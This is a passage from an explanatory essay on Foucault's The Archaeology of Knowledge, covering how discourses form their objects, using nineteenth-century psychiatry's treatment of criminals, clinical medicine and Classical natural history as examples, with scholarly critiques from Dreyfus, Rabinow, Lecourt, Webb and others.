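# Foucault's archaeology of knowledge: how discourses form their objects, with "AGI", "superintelligence" and "existential risk" as test cases

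## What was Foucault trying to do in The Archaeology of Knowledge?

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who wrote about madness, medicine, prisons, sexuality and the sciences that study human beings. *The Archaeology of Knowledge* came out in French in 1969, around the time the Collège de France gave him a chair, which he named the history of systems of thought. The book is about method, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)*, it is his only major book that is not a historical study. Foucault (1969) uses "archaeology" to mean a way of describing the rules under which certain statements, and the things they are about, could appear at a given time. The book's best-known claim is that discourses (roughly, bodies of statements with rules of their own) form the objects they speak of.

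Foucault had already written three histories before he set out his method in *The Archaeology of Knowledge*. Each began by asking how a field of knowledge became possible. In *History of Madness* (1961) he asked how Europeans came to regard the mad as mentally ill, and whether this was a discovery, as psychiatrists believed. In *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963) he asked how doctors came to base medicine on the close observation of patients around the time of the French Revolution. In *The Order of Things* (1966) he asked what counted as knowledge in each period since the Renaissance, and how "man" became an object of study for human sciences such as psychology and sociology.

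By 1969 he found fault with all three books. The book on madness, he wrote, had given far too much room to what he called an "experiment" (the French word also means experience), as if an anonymous subject had lived through the whole history. In the book on the clinic he had leaned too often on structural analysis. *The Order of Things* had so little guidance on method that readers could take it for the portrait of an entire culture. Some of the pressure to do better came from a circle of young philosophers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, close to the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who put questions to him for their journal. Kingston University's *Synopsis of Michel Foucault, 'Réponse au Cercle d'épistémologie'* describes his long reply, which he quickly reworked into part of *The Archaeology of Knowledge*.

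### The notions he suspended

Foucault criticized a familiar way of writing the history of ideas, in which the historian follows a thought from its beginnings, through the authors who passed it on, to its mature form. He believed that historians were already giving this up without having a theory of what they were doing. Economic historians had turned to slow processes, such as the history of sea routes, corn or crop rotation, while historians of science were looking instead for breaks. Foucault thought that both groups had changed how they used documents in the same way. They sorted them into series and levels, much as an archaeologist treats silent monuments, and no longer treated them mainly as traces of a voice that the historian must bring back to life. He punned that history now "aspires to the condition of archaeology".

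Foucault had a philosophical objection to continuous history, which he called a "privileged shelter for the sovereignty of consciousness". If history is continuous, then whatever has escaped human consciousness can in principle be recovered by it, and the thinking subject remains the source of meaning. Foucault held that Marx, Nietzsche, psychoanalysis, linguistics and ethnology had each pushed the subject out of the centre, and that people who spoke of living, continuous history were trying to put it back. He was implicitly responding to Jean-Paul Sartre, the leading French philosopher of the previous generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003) reports that Foucault rejected Sartre's choice of the individual subject as the starting point of analysis, and mocked it as "transcendental narcissism".

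So Foucault began by setting aside the concepts historians use to connect and group texts and events. He rejected tradition because it lets historians treat scattered events as one persisting thing, and he thought influence "of too magical a kind" to analyse. He set aside development, evolution and the spirit of an age for similar reasons, then questioned groupings that look much more solid. "Literature" and "politics" are recent categories that fit medieval writing only in hindsight. A missal, an anthology of poems and one volume of a long history are all books, but they are not units in the same sense. Even an author's complete works depend on an editor's decisions about what belongs in them. In Nietzsche's case the candidates range from the published books to postcards signed "Dionysos" and notebooks that mix laundry bills with drafts of aphorisms. Foucault also gave up looking for a secret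 origin behind every beginning and an unspoken text beneath the spoken one.

Foucault suspended these notions without declaring them false, and asked what justified historians in using them. In practice he still started from ready-made groupings such as medicine, grammar and political economy, but he kept them only long enough to ask what held them together.

After the clearing, Foucault is left with a very large but finite stock of things that people actually said or wrote. He asked why one particular statement appeared and no other in its place. Linguists work on similar material but look for rules that could generate any number of further sentences, while historians of thought look for what the speaker really meant. Foucault wanted neither, so he needed another way to find order in the stock.

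### Four failed answers

Thomas Willis wrote about headaches in the seventeenth century and Jean-Martin Charcot in the nineteenth. We place both in the history of medicine. Foucault asked what makes them part of the same history, and he tried four answers.

The most natural hypothesis is that statements belong together when they concern the same object. All of psychopathology would then be about madness. But Foucault argued that the madness doctors described in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries was not the madness that appeared in court sentences or police measures. He also argued that the illnesses changed between the early psychiatrists Pinel and Esquirol and their successor Bleuler, a century later: "we are not dealing with the same madmen". Narrowing the topic to melancholia or neurosis does not help, since each of those discourses reworked its object as well. Of the four arguments,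 this one requires the reader to accept the most, because it rests on the premise that mental illness was constituted by everything people said in naming, dividing and explaining it. Someone who thinks that Pinel and Bleuler were describing the same disorders, one of them better than the other, will not accept that premise, and the example alone does not establish it.

Foucault also rejected the idea that a common style gives a discourse its unity. Nineteenth-century medicine had at first seemed to him to consist of descriptions that shared a vocabulary and a way of looking at the body. But doctors also made hypotheses about life and death, ethical choices, decisions about treatment, rules for hospitals and models for teaching. Their way of describing also kept changing, as inspection by eye, ear and hand gave way to the microscope and the laboratory test, and as files and instruments took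 over part of the observing that the doctor had once done alone.

A fixed set of concepts looked more promising as the basis for the unity of grammar. The grammarians of Port-Royal, a seventeenth-century French school, defined the sentence by judgement, the verb by the logical copula ("is") and the word as the sign of a representation. Some eighteenth-century additions, such as Beauzée's notion of the complement, fit this scheme. But some grammarians came to hold that sounds had an expressive value of their own, or that a verb simply names an action, and these ideas contradict the Port-Royal definitions. If a shared set of concepts were the test, a century of grammar would have to be divided into separate bodies of work that share only a name.

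Foucault's last argument is that persistent themes cannot define a discourse, because one theme can belong to two discourses and one discourse can hold opposed themes. The idea that species evolve runs from the eighteenth century to Darwin. In the eighteenth century it rested on a continuous table of related species, which was either complete from the start or filled up over time. In the nineteenth it rested on separate groups of organisms and their interactions with an environment. His example of opposed themes within one discourse is economics in the time of Quesnay, the leading figure among the Physiocrats, who took land to be the source of wealth. Quesnay and his opponents defined coinage, explained prices and calculated the cost of labour in the same way. They still disagreed about how value forms, because it could be derived either from exchange or from the payment for a day's work.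 This is the strongest of Foucault's four arguments, since anyone who wants to define a discourse by its doctrines has to answer both cases.

Foucault still thought that medicine, grammar and economics might each have a unity, because each failure suggested another way to look for it. The objects differ, but perhaps a rule governs which of them could appear, and when. The theories of value conflict, but the same concepts made both possible. He therefore proposed to look for the unity of a discourse in regularities in how its elements are dispersed. The elements appear in a certain order, some occur together, some exclude others, and a change in one place brings changes elsewhere. Where we can describe such a regularity among objects, types of statement, concepts or thematic choices, Foucault says there is a *discursive formation*. He chose the term to avoid "science", "theory" and "ideology",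 which carry too many assumptions. The *rules of formation* are the conditions under which those elements exist, coexist, persist, change and disappear.

Foucault gave no argument in this chapter that the list of four is complete, although, according to Kingston University's summary, he had claimed in his reply to the Paris circle that the four criteria cover every aspect of discourse. He was more careful about the outcome, writing that he had no proof that the formations he found would coincide with medicine, economics or grammar as we know them, and that they might cut across these in unexpected places.

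### Statements and sentences

All this depends on the word "statement", which Foucault had used for a hundred pages without defining it. His example is the French typewriter keyboard, whose letters begin A, Z, E, R, T. He wrote that the keyboard itself is not a statement, and is at most a tool for writing statements. But when a typing manual lists the same letters in the same order, the list is a statement that French typewriters have this layout, even though it has no verb and is not a sentence. Conjugation tables, family trees, account books and graphs are statements in the same way.

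In Foucault's example, the list of letters in a typing manual is a statement because it meets four conditions. Copying the letters is not enough, since a keyboard also copies a model and is not a statement. First, the list relates to a domain of things it can be about, here the layouts of machines. Second, it has a speaker's position that any competent person could fill. Third, it has related statements around it, such as the exercises that presuppose it. Fourth, it has a material form that allows repetition, so a second printing contains the same statement.

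For Foucault, the number of sentences is a poor guide to the number of statements. A notice printed side by side in three languages is one statement in three sentences. "Dreams fulfil desires" is one sentence, but it makes different statements in Plato and in Freud, because each time it responds to different problems and is checked in different ways. Foucault also rejected the logician's unit, the proposition. "No one heard" and "It is true that no one heard" express the same proposition, but only the first can open a novel as a plain observation. The second belongs to an argument, even if a silent one. Speech acts, the English-language philosophers' term for what a speaker does in saying something, don't match statements either, since a single promise or contract often takes several statements. He concluded that the statement is a function rather than a unit of language, and that this function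 makes a set of marks count as something said, in relation to other things said.

Foucault admitted that he had used the word "discourse" for the whole domain of statements, for a group of statements that one can single out, and for a regulated practice. He settled on defining a discourse as the group of statements that belong to a single system of formation, and on that basis he spoke of clinical discourse, economic discourse or the discourse of natural history. The definition is somewhat circular, because one identifies a discourse by its system of formation and finds that system by describing the discourse's statements. Foucault dealt with this by starting from a provisional grouping and revising it as he described the statements. This is a reasonable procedure, though it leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever is describing.

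### Where the method came from, and what came after

Foucault first acknowledged a debt to French historians and philosophers of science. Gaston Bachelard had argued that scientists' own way of thinking puts obstacles in their path, and that science advances by breaking with it. Georges Canguilhem, who sponsored Foucault's thesis on madness, wrote the history of concepts as a series of changes in the rules for using them. He distrusted the search for forerunners, in which a historian finds the word "reflex" in an old text and concludes that the modern idea was already there.

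Krarup (2021), in *Archaeological Methodology*, points out that Foucault never explained outright why he called his method "archaeology", and argues that he took the word, along with a way of making comparisons, from Georges Dumézil, a historian of Indo-European myth who was his mentor and friend. In 1949 Dumézil had called for an archaeology of representations alongside the archaeology of objects and sites. His model was comparative linguistics. The resemblance between English *father* and Latin *pater* proves nothing by itself, but finding the same shift in *fish* and *piscis*, and in *foot* and *pes*, points to a common descent. Foucault thanked Dumézil in the preface to *History of Madness* and again in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, so the debt in method is well attested, but it is an inference that the word also came from Dumézil. Foucault himself once pointed to Kant,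 who used the word in some late jottings, but Krarup finds no usable method there.

In the 1970s Foucault began to speak of genealogy, a term he took from Nietzsche. On the usual account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, archaeology let him compare the discursive formations of different periods, and so suggest that our own way of thinking is not the only possible one, but it could not explain what caused the change from one formation to the next. Genealogy was meant to explain that change. *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison, traces how a system of thought developed through contingent and often petty events. It centres on techniques of power: how guards, teachers and doctors observe people, examine them and hold them to a norm. On this account he still used archaeology to uncover the system whose development he then traced.

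Krarup goes further and denies that the method changed at all. He notes that Foucault had already written about asylums and confinement in 1961, that *Discipline and Punish* still centres on a shared problem to which people gave contradictory answers, and that Foucault was still calling his inquiries archaeological in 1984. This is good evidence of continuity, but *The Archaeology of Knowledge* and *Discipline and Punish* still set out to explain different things. In 1969 Foucault was looking for the rules that held statements together, and power, which organises the whole of the later book, had no comparable place in his definitions.

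## How does a discourse form its objects?

Foucault first tried out his idea of rules of formation on the study of mental illness from the nineteenth century onwards. He started there because a new way of shutting away the mad, in psychiatric hospitals, took hold around 1800, and because several modern notions can be traced back to doctors of that time, such as Pinel and Esquirol in France and Heinroth in Germany. Paranoia goes back to monomania (a madness confined to one idea or impulse), and the intelligence quotient to the first notion of imbecility. These notions can't be traced further back. Comparing Du Laurens, a physician of about 1600, with Kraepelin, who classified mental illnesses around 1900, shows only chance resemblances.

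These reasons are in slight tension with Foucault's earlier claim that Pinel and Bleuler were not dealing with the same madmen, because if paranoia descends from monomania, something carries over from one generation of doctors to the next. But Foucault needed only a provisional boundary, and doctors can inherit a notion and apply it to different people on different grounds.

The period suited Foucault because its objects were numerous, mostly new and often short-lived. Doctors had long treated hallucinations, speech disorders and disturbances of movement as signs of madness, though they had described them differently. They now added minor oddities of behaviour, sexual deviations, hypnosis, lesions of the nervous system, failures to adapt, and crime. They named, redefined, disputed and sometimes dropped these objects, and Foucault asked what rule governed their appearance and disappearance.

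Webb (2013) explains in *Foucault's Archaeology* that Foucault could not find such a rule by collecting cases and generalising, because there is no run of similar cases, and a history of psychopathology would take for granted the very objects whose appearance needs explaining. The rule also has to be narrower than Kant's conditions of possibility, which must hold for anyone to experience any object at all. Foucault wanted the conditions under which these particular objects actually appeared, in one place and period.

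### Surfaces, authorities and grids

Foucault began with the settings in which people first notice that something is wrong with someone, which he called *surfaces of emergence*. For nineteenth-century psychopathology, he named the family, the immediate social group, the workplace and the religious community. Each has norms, and its members tolerate some deviation from them before they demand exclusion. They have their own words for madness and their own ways of rejecting it, and they passed to doctors at least the burden of explaining it, if not always of curing it.

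None of these settings was new, but Foucault thought that art, sexuality and the penal system probably began to work in the same way. Sexual deviation had always offended against custom, and psychiatrists now observed, described and analysed it. Courts had carefully distinguished crime from madness, which they regarded as an excuse, but in the nineteenth century criminality itself came to look like a form of deviance more or less related to madness.

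A historian can't assume that the same conduct stood out equally in every setting. Foucault wrote of distances and thresholds within the surfaces, and Webb takes this geometrical language seriously. The gap between two kinds of conduct may be wide in the family and narrow in art. Idleness and odd dress might alarm a family of shopkeepers but pass unnoticed among painters.

Someone with standing then has to say that what people have noticed is madness. Foucault called those who can do so *authorities of delimitation*. Doctors became the chief authority in the nineteenth century, because they had institutions with their own rules, a profession, a body of knowledge, and recognition from the public, the courts and the government. Lawyers and priests also had authority. Lawyers worked with notions of excuse, non-responsibility and extenuating circumstances, and with ideas such as the crime of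 passion, heredity and danger to society. Priests separated the mystical from the pathological and the supernatural from the abnormal. More surprisingly, Foucault also included literary and art critics, who had begun to treat a work less as an object of taste to judge and more as a language to interpret, in which they could recognise the author's tricks of expression. He did not state the connection with madness, but presumably a critic who reads a work in this way can also read it for signs of a disturbed mind.

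For Webb, someone qualifies as such an authority if they can draw the line and others accept it and build on it. So a title or an office doesn't settle the matter, and a historian has to look at what other people did with the definitions.

*Grids of specification* are the systems by which people divide, classify and relate the kinds of madness. Foucault listed four for the nineteenth century. The first was the soul, understood as a ranked group of partly overlapping faculties, and the second was the body, a volume of organs joined by networks. The third was the individual's life history, with its phases, traces of earlier events and relapses. The fourth was the set of correlations between the nervous system and the mind, which act on each other. The grid affects which illnesses a doctor can tell apart. A doctor who thinks of the soul as a set of faculties can describe a madness of the will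 that leaves the judgement sound. One who thinks in organs will look for a lesion, and one who follows a life history may see an outburst as the return of something from childhood.

### Why the list is not enough

After setting out these headings, Foucault at once called the description inadequate. A reader might take it for a production line in which families pick out the mad, courts pick out the mad criminals, and psychiatrists receive both and label them. Foucault denied that families decide who is mad and present the patients for analysis, or that the legal system sees the paranoia behind a murder or the neurosis behind a sexual offence. On his view, a discourse does more than set out, "like words on a page", objects that were already there.

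Foucault's second complaint was that he had only given a list. He had not explained why it had these headings and not others, or how three such different kinds of condition could make up a *system* of formation. Webb points out that this fault is connected to the first. Families, courts and classifications do not yield finished objects, because an object appears only when a discourse brings them into relation, and the same relations hold the list together. This explains how the conditions form a system, but it does not show that the list is complete. Foucault raised that question and did not return to it in the chapter, so anyone who applies the scheme to another field should treat the three headings as a starting point.

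### How the criminal became a psychiatric object

Foucault then took crime as his test case. From as early as Esquirol, psychiatrists wrote about murder, suicide, crimes of passion, sexual offences, some kinds of theft, and vagrancy. They went on to write about heredity, perversions, criminal impulses, suggestibility and self-punishing behaviour.

*La peligrosidad y el individuo peligroso en la historiografía francesa* (Guignard, 2025), the historian Laurence Guignard's survey of French research on the "dangerous individual", supplies some of the legal background that Foucault left out. Article 64 of the 1810 penal code held that there was no crime if the accused was in a state of dementia at the time, or acted under a force he could not resist. The idea came from Roman law and covered conditions that anyone could recognise, such as dementia, fury and imbecility. In the 1820s, French courts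 tried a series of murders by people who otherwise seemed sane. Nobody could find a motive, and the details were often strange and cruel. One of the accused, Papavoine, had killed two children in front of their mother in the Bois de Vincennes. Esquirol and his pupil Georget explained such killings as cases of *homicidal monomania*, an illness whose only symptom might be the murder itself.

Foucault thought it inadequate to say that these doctors had discovered a resemblance between some criminals and some madmen. He wanted to know what made such observations possible, and how later psychiatrists could take them up, correct them or disprove them. He granted that social causes such as bourgeois morality, stricter policing, the new penal code and a rise in crime were no doubt at work, but he held that they could not by themselves form objects for psychiatry. He asserted this more than he argued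 it, but the legal history gives him some support. The code had excused the insane for more than a decade before the trials of the 1820s, and by itself it pointed only to the madness that everyone could already see.

On Foucault's account, a group of five relations at work in psychiatric discourse formed the new objects. In one of these, psychiatrists related the categories of penal law, with their degrees of diminished responsibility, to descriptions of a person's faculties, aptitudes, level of development, reactions to surroundings, and inborn, acquired or inherited character. The question of guilt thus became partly a question about what sort of person the accused was.

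Foucault called the relation between medical and judicial authority "really complex". Doctors accepted without reservation that courts define the crime, establish its circumstances and set the punishment. But they reserved the right to analyse the crime's origin and how far the criminal was responsible for it. In principle, a judge and a doctor could both assess the same act without interfering with each other's authority.

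The other relations concern information, norms and confinement. Courts learned about the accused from interrogation, police reports and the investigation, while doctors used a questionnaire, a clinical examination, a search for antecedents and the patient's life story. Psychiatry brought these two ways of gathering information together. It also connected the norms of family life, sexual conduct and penal law with a table of symptoms and diseases, so that breaking a norm could be a sign of illness. Finally, it connected the hospital, where doctors confine people to cure them and have criteria for recovery, with the prison, which has its own punishments and its own criteria for good conduct and release.

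A murder without a motive shows how these relations work together. Judges of the time used material evidence of motive and intention to establish whether an act was rational, so when the motive was missing, more police evidence might not complete the case. A doctor who had questioned the prisoner about his childhood and relatives could explain the act by an irresistible impulse instead. The killing then counted as a symptom and the killer as a person of doubtful responsibility, and the court had to consider a hospital as well as a prison. These links made a baffling defendant into a homicidal monomaniac.

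Guignard, whose research covers French courts in the first half of the century, found that judges and psychiatrists in the Paris region fought over homicidal monomania between 1825 and 1836, while the idea was more prominent in the assize court at Rennes, where relations were calmer. Several times it led a court to apply Article 64. Even so, psychiatric experts reported in fewer than 2 per cent of trials before 1865, and their reports were one piece of evidence among others. Their position improved in the 1860s, when medicine turned from moral to organic explanations and experts could point to a physical symptom, the kind of proof courts already used.

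These findings do not refute Foucault, who was describing what psychiatrists could speak about, not how often judges listened. But his claim that society in this period "psychologised and pathologised" the delinquent needs qualifying, because until the 1860s this happened in medical treatises and a few famous trials and was unusual in everyday justice. Guignard quotes a later article in which Foucault said something similar, describing psychiatry as entering criminal justice "from above", through the gravest crimes. He had already returned to the material in his 1974–75 lectures, published as *Abnormal* (2003). One lecture discusses motiveless crime and Henriette Cornier, a murderer whose case Parisian doctors debated in 1826. It gives medical and judicial power a prominent place, whereas in 1969 he had treated the link between those two authorities as one relation among five.

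### What stays the same when the objects change

Foucault generalised from the case of the criminal that nineteenth-century psychiatry was characterised by how it formed its widely scattered objects, none of which was privileged. He argued that to define a discursive formation by its objects, a historian must establish the group of relations that forms them and show how each object finds its place there. The historian must also show that the same relations can yield objects that exclude one another, at the same time or in succession, without the relations having to change.

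That last requirement is hard to meet, and the chapter contains no worked example of it. Guignard's history contains a possible one. The early psychiatrists held that mental illnesses were partial and passing, and that doctors could cure them by speaking to the reason the patient still had. Homicidal monomania belonged to this way of thinking. After 1860 the biological notion of degeneration became prominent, and in 1886 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing explained the sort of monstrous crime that had puzzled judges in the 1820s as sadism, within the general framework of degeneration. The same killer can hardly be both a degenerate and a person of generally sound reason with one passing illness. Yet both diagnoses rest on a medical examination, treat the crime as a sign of something else and bear on responsibility. In Foucault's terms they would be incompatible objects of a single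 formation.

The example also shows that the test is imprecise. When medicine turned to organic causes, experts and courts began to deal with each other differently, so one could equally say that the relations had changed and a new formation had begun. Foucault did not say how much the relations can change before they count as different.

Foucault held that the objects of a discourse change, as do the domain they make up, the points at which they emerge and the ways people characterise them. The relation between the surfaces on which objects appear, on which authorities mark them off and on which people analyse them stays constant. Psychiatrists can therefore keep making discoveries and correcting errors within one system of formation, and the history of that system need not match the history of the discipline. A historian dating the birth of psychopathology would look for the first use of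 the word and for the moment when the field separated from neurology and psychology. The system Foucault described does not appear to have the same dates or borders, and he considered "psychopathology" only a classifying label for the objects the system accounts for.

### Primary, secondary and discursive relations

All this could be mistaken for ordinary social history, so Foucault distinguished his relations from two other kinds. *Primary relations* hold between institutions, techniques and social forms, whatever anyone says about them. A historian can study how the bourgeois family and the courts were connected in the nineteenth century without reading any psychiatry. *Secondary relations* are those that speakers themselves describe, as when a psychiatrist explains crime by family background. *Discursive relations* are the links that a discourse must set up before anyone can speak of its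 objects, such as the link that allowed a psychiatrist to read the breach of a family norm as a symptom.

Foucault insisted that the three kinds of relation do not coincide. What psychiatrists said about families and crime did not reproduce the real dependencies between families and courts, or the links that had made criminal impulses something psychiatrists could theorize about. A psychiatrist could be wrong about families and still rely on those links without mentioning them.

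Foucault placed discursive relations "at the limit of discourse", though he explained this mostly by saying where they are not. They are not inside discourse, like the logical or rhetorical ties between sentences, or outside it, like a constraint that forces people to say certain things. Analysing the object will not reveal them either. A doctor could study the concept of monomania closely and never find the relation between the hospital and the prison. Foucault first wrote that these relations offer discourse its objects, then corrected himself because "offer" suggests that the objects already existed.

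Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, and Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist, discussed their interpretation with Foucault and thought that he gave discursive relations a certain priority over primary and secondary ones. In *Michel Foucault: Beyond Structuralism and Hermeneutics* (1983), they count this among the most important and least discussed claims in *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, and they use the university to make it plausible. A university depends on economic, political and family arrangements, on buildings and on ways of teaching, which are all primary relations. Its administrators, professors and students also share, to some extent, an idea of what a university is, which is a secondary relation. On their reading of Foucault, the university is unified by the rules about which talk of higher education, and whose talk, people take seriously at a given time, rather than by either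 of these kinds of relation.

Dreyfus and Rabinow found the view interesting but in the end implausible. Training a feudal elite to speak like the regents of a Californian university would not produce a modern university, because institutions and practices have to sustain the talk. Foucault acknowledged the difficulty when he wrote that the problem was to show what is specific to discursive relations and how they interact with the other two kinds. Dreyfus and Rabinow object that he then had remarkably little to say about it. The chapter on objects supports their objection, since it lists five links between courts and medicine but does not explain how the actual connections between families and courts made those links easier or harder to establish.

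Dominique Lecourt, a Marxist and a pupil of Althusser, had reached a similar verdict in a 1970 review, soon after the book appeared. He praised Foucault for seeing that discourse has a material existence in institutions, but judged the attempt to work this out a relative failure that only Marx's theory of history could put right. He argued in particular that Foucault could not connect his history of discourse with economic, political and legal life.

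Dreyfus and Rabinow also consider a more modest reading. On this reading, what people say has many causes outside discourse, but a historian may still be able to describe the rules of what they say, and make those rules intelligible, without referring to those causes. Most of the chapter on objects needs only this reading. The exception is the remark that social processes could not by themselves form psychiatric objects, which is a claim about what those processes can cause.

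### Neither words nor things

Foucault argued that new objects are rare because so much has to be in place before anyone can speak of them. "One cannot speak of anything at any time", he wrote, and it is not enough for people to open their eyes or pay attention. An object exists under the positive conditions of a complex group of relations. He rejected the picture behind the usual explanation, in which the object waits in limbo until someone removes an obstacle such as prejudice, ignorance or poor instruments.

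Webb suspects that Foucault had Bachelard's obstacles in mind. Lecourt regards Foucault's treatment of objects as the most novel part of the book. Foucault had long attacked the idea of a sovereign subject, and now he also attacked the idea of the object that goes with it. On Lecourt's reading, a historian who compares the objects of a science with those of the errors before it will see a break but have no explanation for it. Bachelard's own explanation relied on the scientist's images and unconscious wishes, and so reintroduced the subject.

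Foucault therefore made it a rule not to write a "history of the referent", meaning a history of the actual thing behind the words. In the psychiatric example, he does not ask who was really mad in a given period, whether their troubles were the ones we know today, whether witches were madwomen whom nobody recognised, or whether doctors wrongly turned mystical experience into illness. "What, in short, we wish to do is to dispense with 'things'", he wrote. He meant this as a restriction on his own kind of history, since he added that a history of the referent is no doubt possible and that he had no wish to exclude it.

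According to a footnote to the passage, Foucault also directed the rule against his own book on madness. Dreyfus and Rabinow explain that in that book he had taken madness to be an experience outside discourse that each age tried to capture in its own terms. He had made a point similar to the rule about science in his reply to the Paris circle. According to Kingston University's summary, he argued there that the referent does not contain the law of the scientific object, and that scientists do not found a science by a simple act of rupture or decision.

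Foucault also refused to study words in place of the things he had given up. What "melancholia" meant in a given period, or how "psychosis" differed from "neurosis", is a legitimate subject, but it does not show how crime could become a matter for medical experts. A dictionary from 1830 might define "monomania" without explaining why a court should listen to a doctor.

The French title of *The Order of Things* is *Les mots et les choses*, "words and things". Foucault later called it the serious title of a problem and the ironic title of a book that turned out to have a different task. He described that task as treating discourses no longer as groups of signs but "as practices that systematically form the objects of which they speak". Webb allows that one may call such objects constructed, but warns that the word can mislead if it suggests that they are not fully real and that a clever critic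 could make them disappear. Foucault granted that discourses consist of signs, but argued that they do more than use these signs to designate things, and that he had to describe this "more". In the psychiatric case it includes everything that connected a prisoner's childhood with the degree of his guilt.

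## Who may speak, with which concepts and theories?

Besides the rules for objects, Foucault described rules for how people can speak within a discourse, which concepts they can use and which theories they can hold. His main examples were nineteenth-century doctors, seventeenth- and eighteenth-century naturalists, and the writers on wealth who came before modern economists.

### The doctor

Nineteenth-century doctors described symptoms, wrote life histories, interpreted signs, argued by analogy, calculated frequencies and ran experiments. Foucault called these ways of speaking *enunciative modalities*. He had already given up the idea that medicine had one style, so he looked for another link between these modalities in what a person needs to speak as a doctor: a status, a site to speak from, and a position in relation to the patient or the disease.

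Status matters because "medical statements cannot come from anybody". A neighbour who says that a child has measles is making a casual observation, but a doctor who says the same thing is making a diagnosis. Webb attributes the difference to the doctor's place in a network of institutions, laws and standards of competence. Doctors also deal with judges, officials and priests, who have their own standing. A doctor's role varies with who sends for him, since a private patient who pays for a consultation has a different claim on him from a state that expects him to protect a whole population. Foucault thought the doctor's status changed profoundly at the end of the eighteenth century, when industrial societies began to treat the health of the population as an economic requirement.

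Foucault named four institutional sites from which doctors spoke. In the hospital, a ranked staff observed many patients systematically and could count how often a symptom occurred. In private practice, a doctor saw far fewer patients but knew their background and surroundings better. The laboratory supplied general truths about the body and some of the signs by which doctors recognised a disease or a cure. The last site was the "library" or documentary field, which held treatises, published case histories, and statistics on epidemics, climate and mortality.

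The ranking of these sites changed. Eighteenth-century doctors had valued private practice above the hospital because they thought a disease, like a plant, shows its true nature in its natural surroundings. In the nineteenth century, hospital doctors compared large numbers of patients, so that individual peculiarities cancelled out. A disease came to look less like a species with essential features and more like an average process with typical stages. Doctors also brought the laboratory into their daily work, and relied more on documents and less on the authority of old books.

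A doctor also takes different positions towards what he is talking about. He asks questions, listens, looks, touches, and reads marks on the body as signs of something inside it. With instruments he can move from the symptom to the organ, then to the tissue and the cell. He exchanges case histories with colleagues, and he teaches. A hospital doctor of the 1830s might question a feverish patient, compare her with fifty similar cases in the records and, if she died, open her body to look for the lesion that had caused her symptoms.

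Foucault's main claim about clinical medicine is that it arose when doctors connected these elements, and he defended it by ruling out the usual explanations. Doctors had practised autopsy long before the nineteenth century, and the Italian anatomist Morgagni was searching organs for the causes of disease in the middle of the eighteenth. Teaching hospitals had existed for decades in Austria and Italy. The argument is weaker for the concept of tissue, because the concept was new and Foucault simply added it to the list. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat had introduced it in a treatise on membranes. Foucault could have argued, though, that a doctor who has the concept knows what to look for in a corpse but still needs wards, records and the standing to compare the dead body with the patient he observed alive.

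In Foucault's view, the set of connections was new. Doctors connected the hospital, where they cared for patients, observed them and tried out treatments, with a way of seeing the body based on the anatomy of diseased organs. They connected what they saw at the bedside with existing records, and their work as healers with their duties as teachers and guardians of public health. These connections also changed what they joined. To bring the hospital and the laboratory together, doctors had to alter the hospital's rules, the standing of its doctors and the purpose of their observations.

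Foucault denied that a new kind of mind, more rational or more observant, stood behind clinical discourse. He described its speaker as a scattered set of positions that no single consciousness ties together. In a footnote he said that "medical gaze", the term he had used in *The Birth of the Clinic*, was not a very happy one, presumably because it suggests a single onlooker. He later revised that book. According to Progressive Geographies' *The two editions of Naissance de la clinique and the English translation*, the 1972 edition has much less of the openly structuralist language of the 1963 edition and includes some quite large additions.

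Historians of medicine have since disputed Foucault's chronology. According to Terrall's review, Othmar Keel's *L'Avènement de la médecine clinique moderne en Europe, 1750-1815* (2001) rejects the idea of a radical break between "pre-clinical" medicine and the practices of the Paris school around 1800. Keel also denies that the classification of diseases was pre-eminent, which calls into question Foucault's contrast between disease as a species and disease as an average process. An article on *The Birth of the Clinic*, *Medical empiricism from one myth to another* (2013), argues that the newer history overturns Foucault's chronology, and that the empiricism of the clinic therefore can't have had the characteristics he gave it. The essays in Caroline Hannaway and Ann La Berge's collection *Constructing Paris Medicine* (1999) also challenge the received picture of the Paris hospitals, although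 a reviewer noted that none of the contributors engages much with Foucault's larger philosophical claims.

Evidence of earlier clinics weakens Foucault's 1969 argument less than his 1963 book, because by 1969 he was himself citing earlier autopsies and teaching hospitals, and needed to claim only that doctors had not yet connected them in this way. Keel's challenge is serious because it concerns practices as well as institutions. If doctors elsewhere in Europe were already combining bedside observation, autopsy and teaching in the later eighteenth century, then Foucault misdated the relation his account depends on. His questions about status, site and position would still be useful for describing that relation.

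### Natural history

Foucault had already seen from grammar that a discipline's concepts may contradict one another, so he described how people in a discipline ordered, borrowed and reworked statements, rather than the concepts themselves. His example was natural history in what he called the Classical period, roughly from the mid-seventeenth century to the end of the eighteenth.

Foucault used *forms of succession* to mean the order in which people place statements and the ways one statement depends on another, as a verification depends on a hypothesis. In *The Order of Things*, he gives a good example by contrasting two naturalists, Aldrovandi and Jonston, who wrote about half a century apart. Aldrovandi put an animal's anatomy on the same level as the methods of capturing it, its allegorical uses, its legendary dwellings and the best ways to cook it. Jonston, whose *Natural History of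 Quadrupeds* appeared in 1657, divided his chapter on the horse into twelve headings, such as its parts, habitat, voice and medicinal uses, and left out the allegories and legends. The Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus later prescribed an order for every description, beginning with the animal's name and ending with a heading called *Litteraria*, for discoveries, traditions, beliefs and poetic figures.

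Foucault concluded that Jonston knew much less than Aldrovandi. But Jonston had gained a way of ordering knowledge that let readers tell what someone had seen from what someone had repeated.

*Forms of coexistence* concern the other statements that people in a discipline have to reckon with, and Foucault divided them into three fields. The *field of presence* holds statements that people take up from elsewhere and accept, criticise or reject. Aldrovandi's field held everything that anyone, including poets, had observed, recounted or imagined about monsters. Classical naturalists excluded hearsay. They also gave up taste and smell, made little use of touch, and found colours a poor basis for comparison, so they worked mainly with lines, surfaces and shapes. Foucault remarked that a blind man in the eighteenth century could do geometry but could not be a naturalist.

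The *field of concomitance* consists of statements from other subjects that serve as models, analogies or higher authorities. Classical naturalists drew on cosmology, theology, biblical commentary, and mathematics, which they understood broadly as a science of order. The French botanist Michel Adanson hoped that botanists would one day pose problems as algebraists do, such as finding a known genus exactly halfway between dog's-bane and borage.

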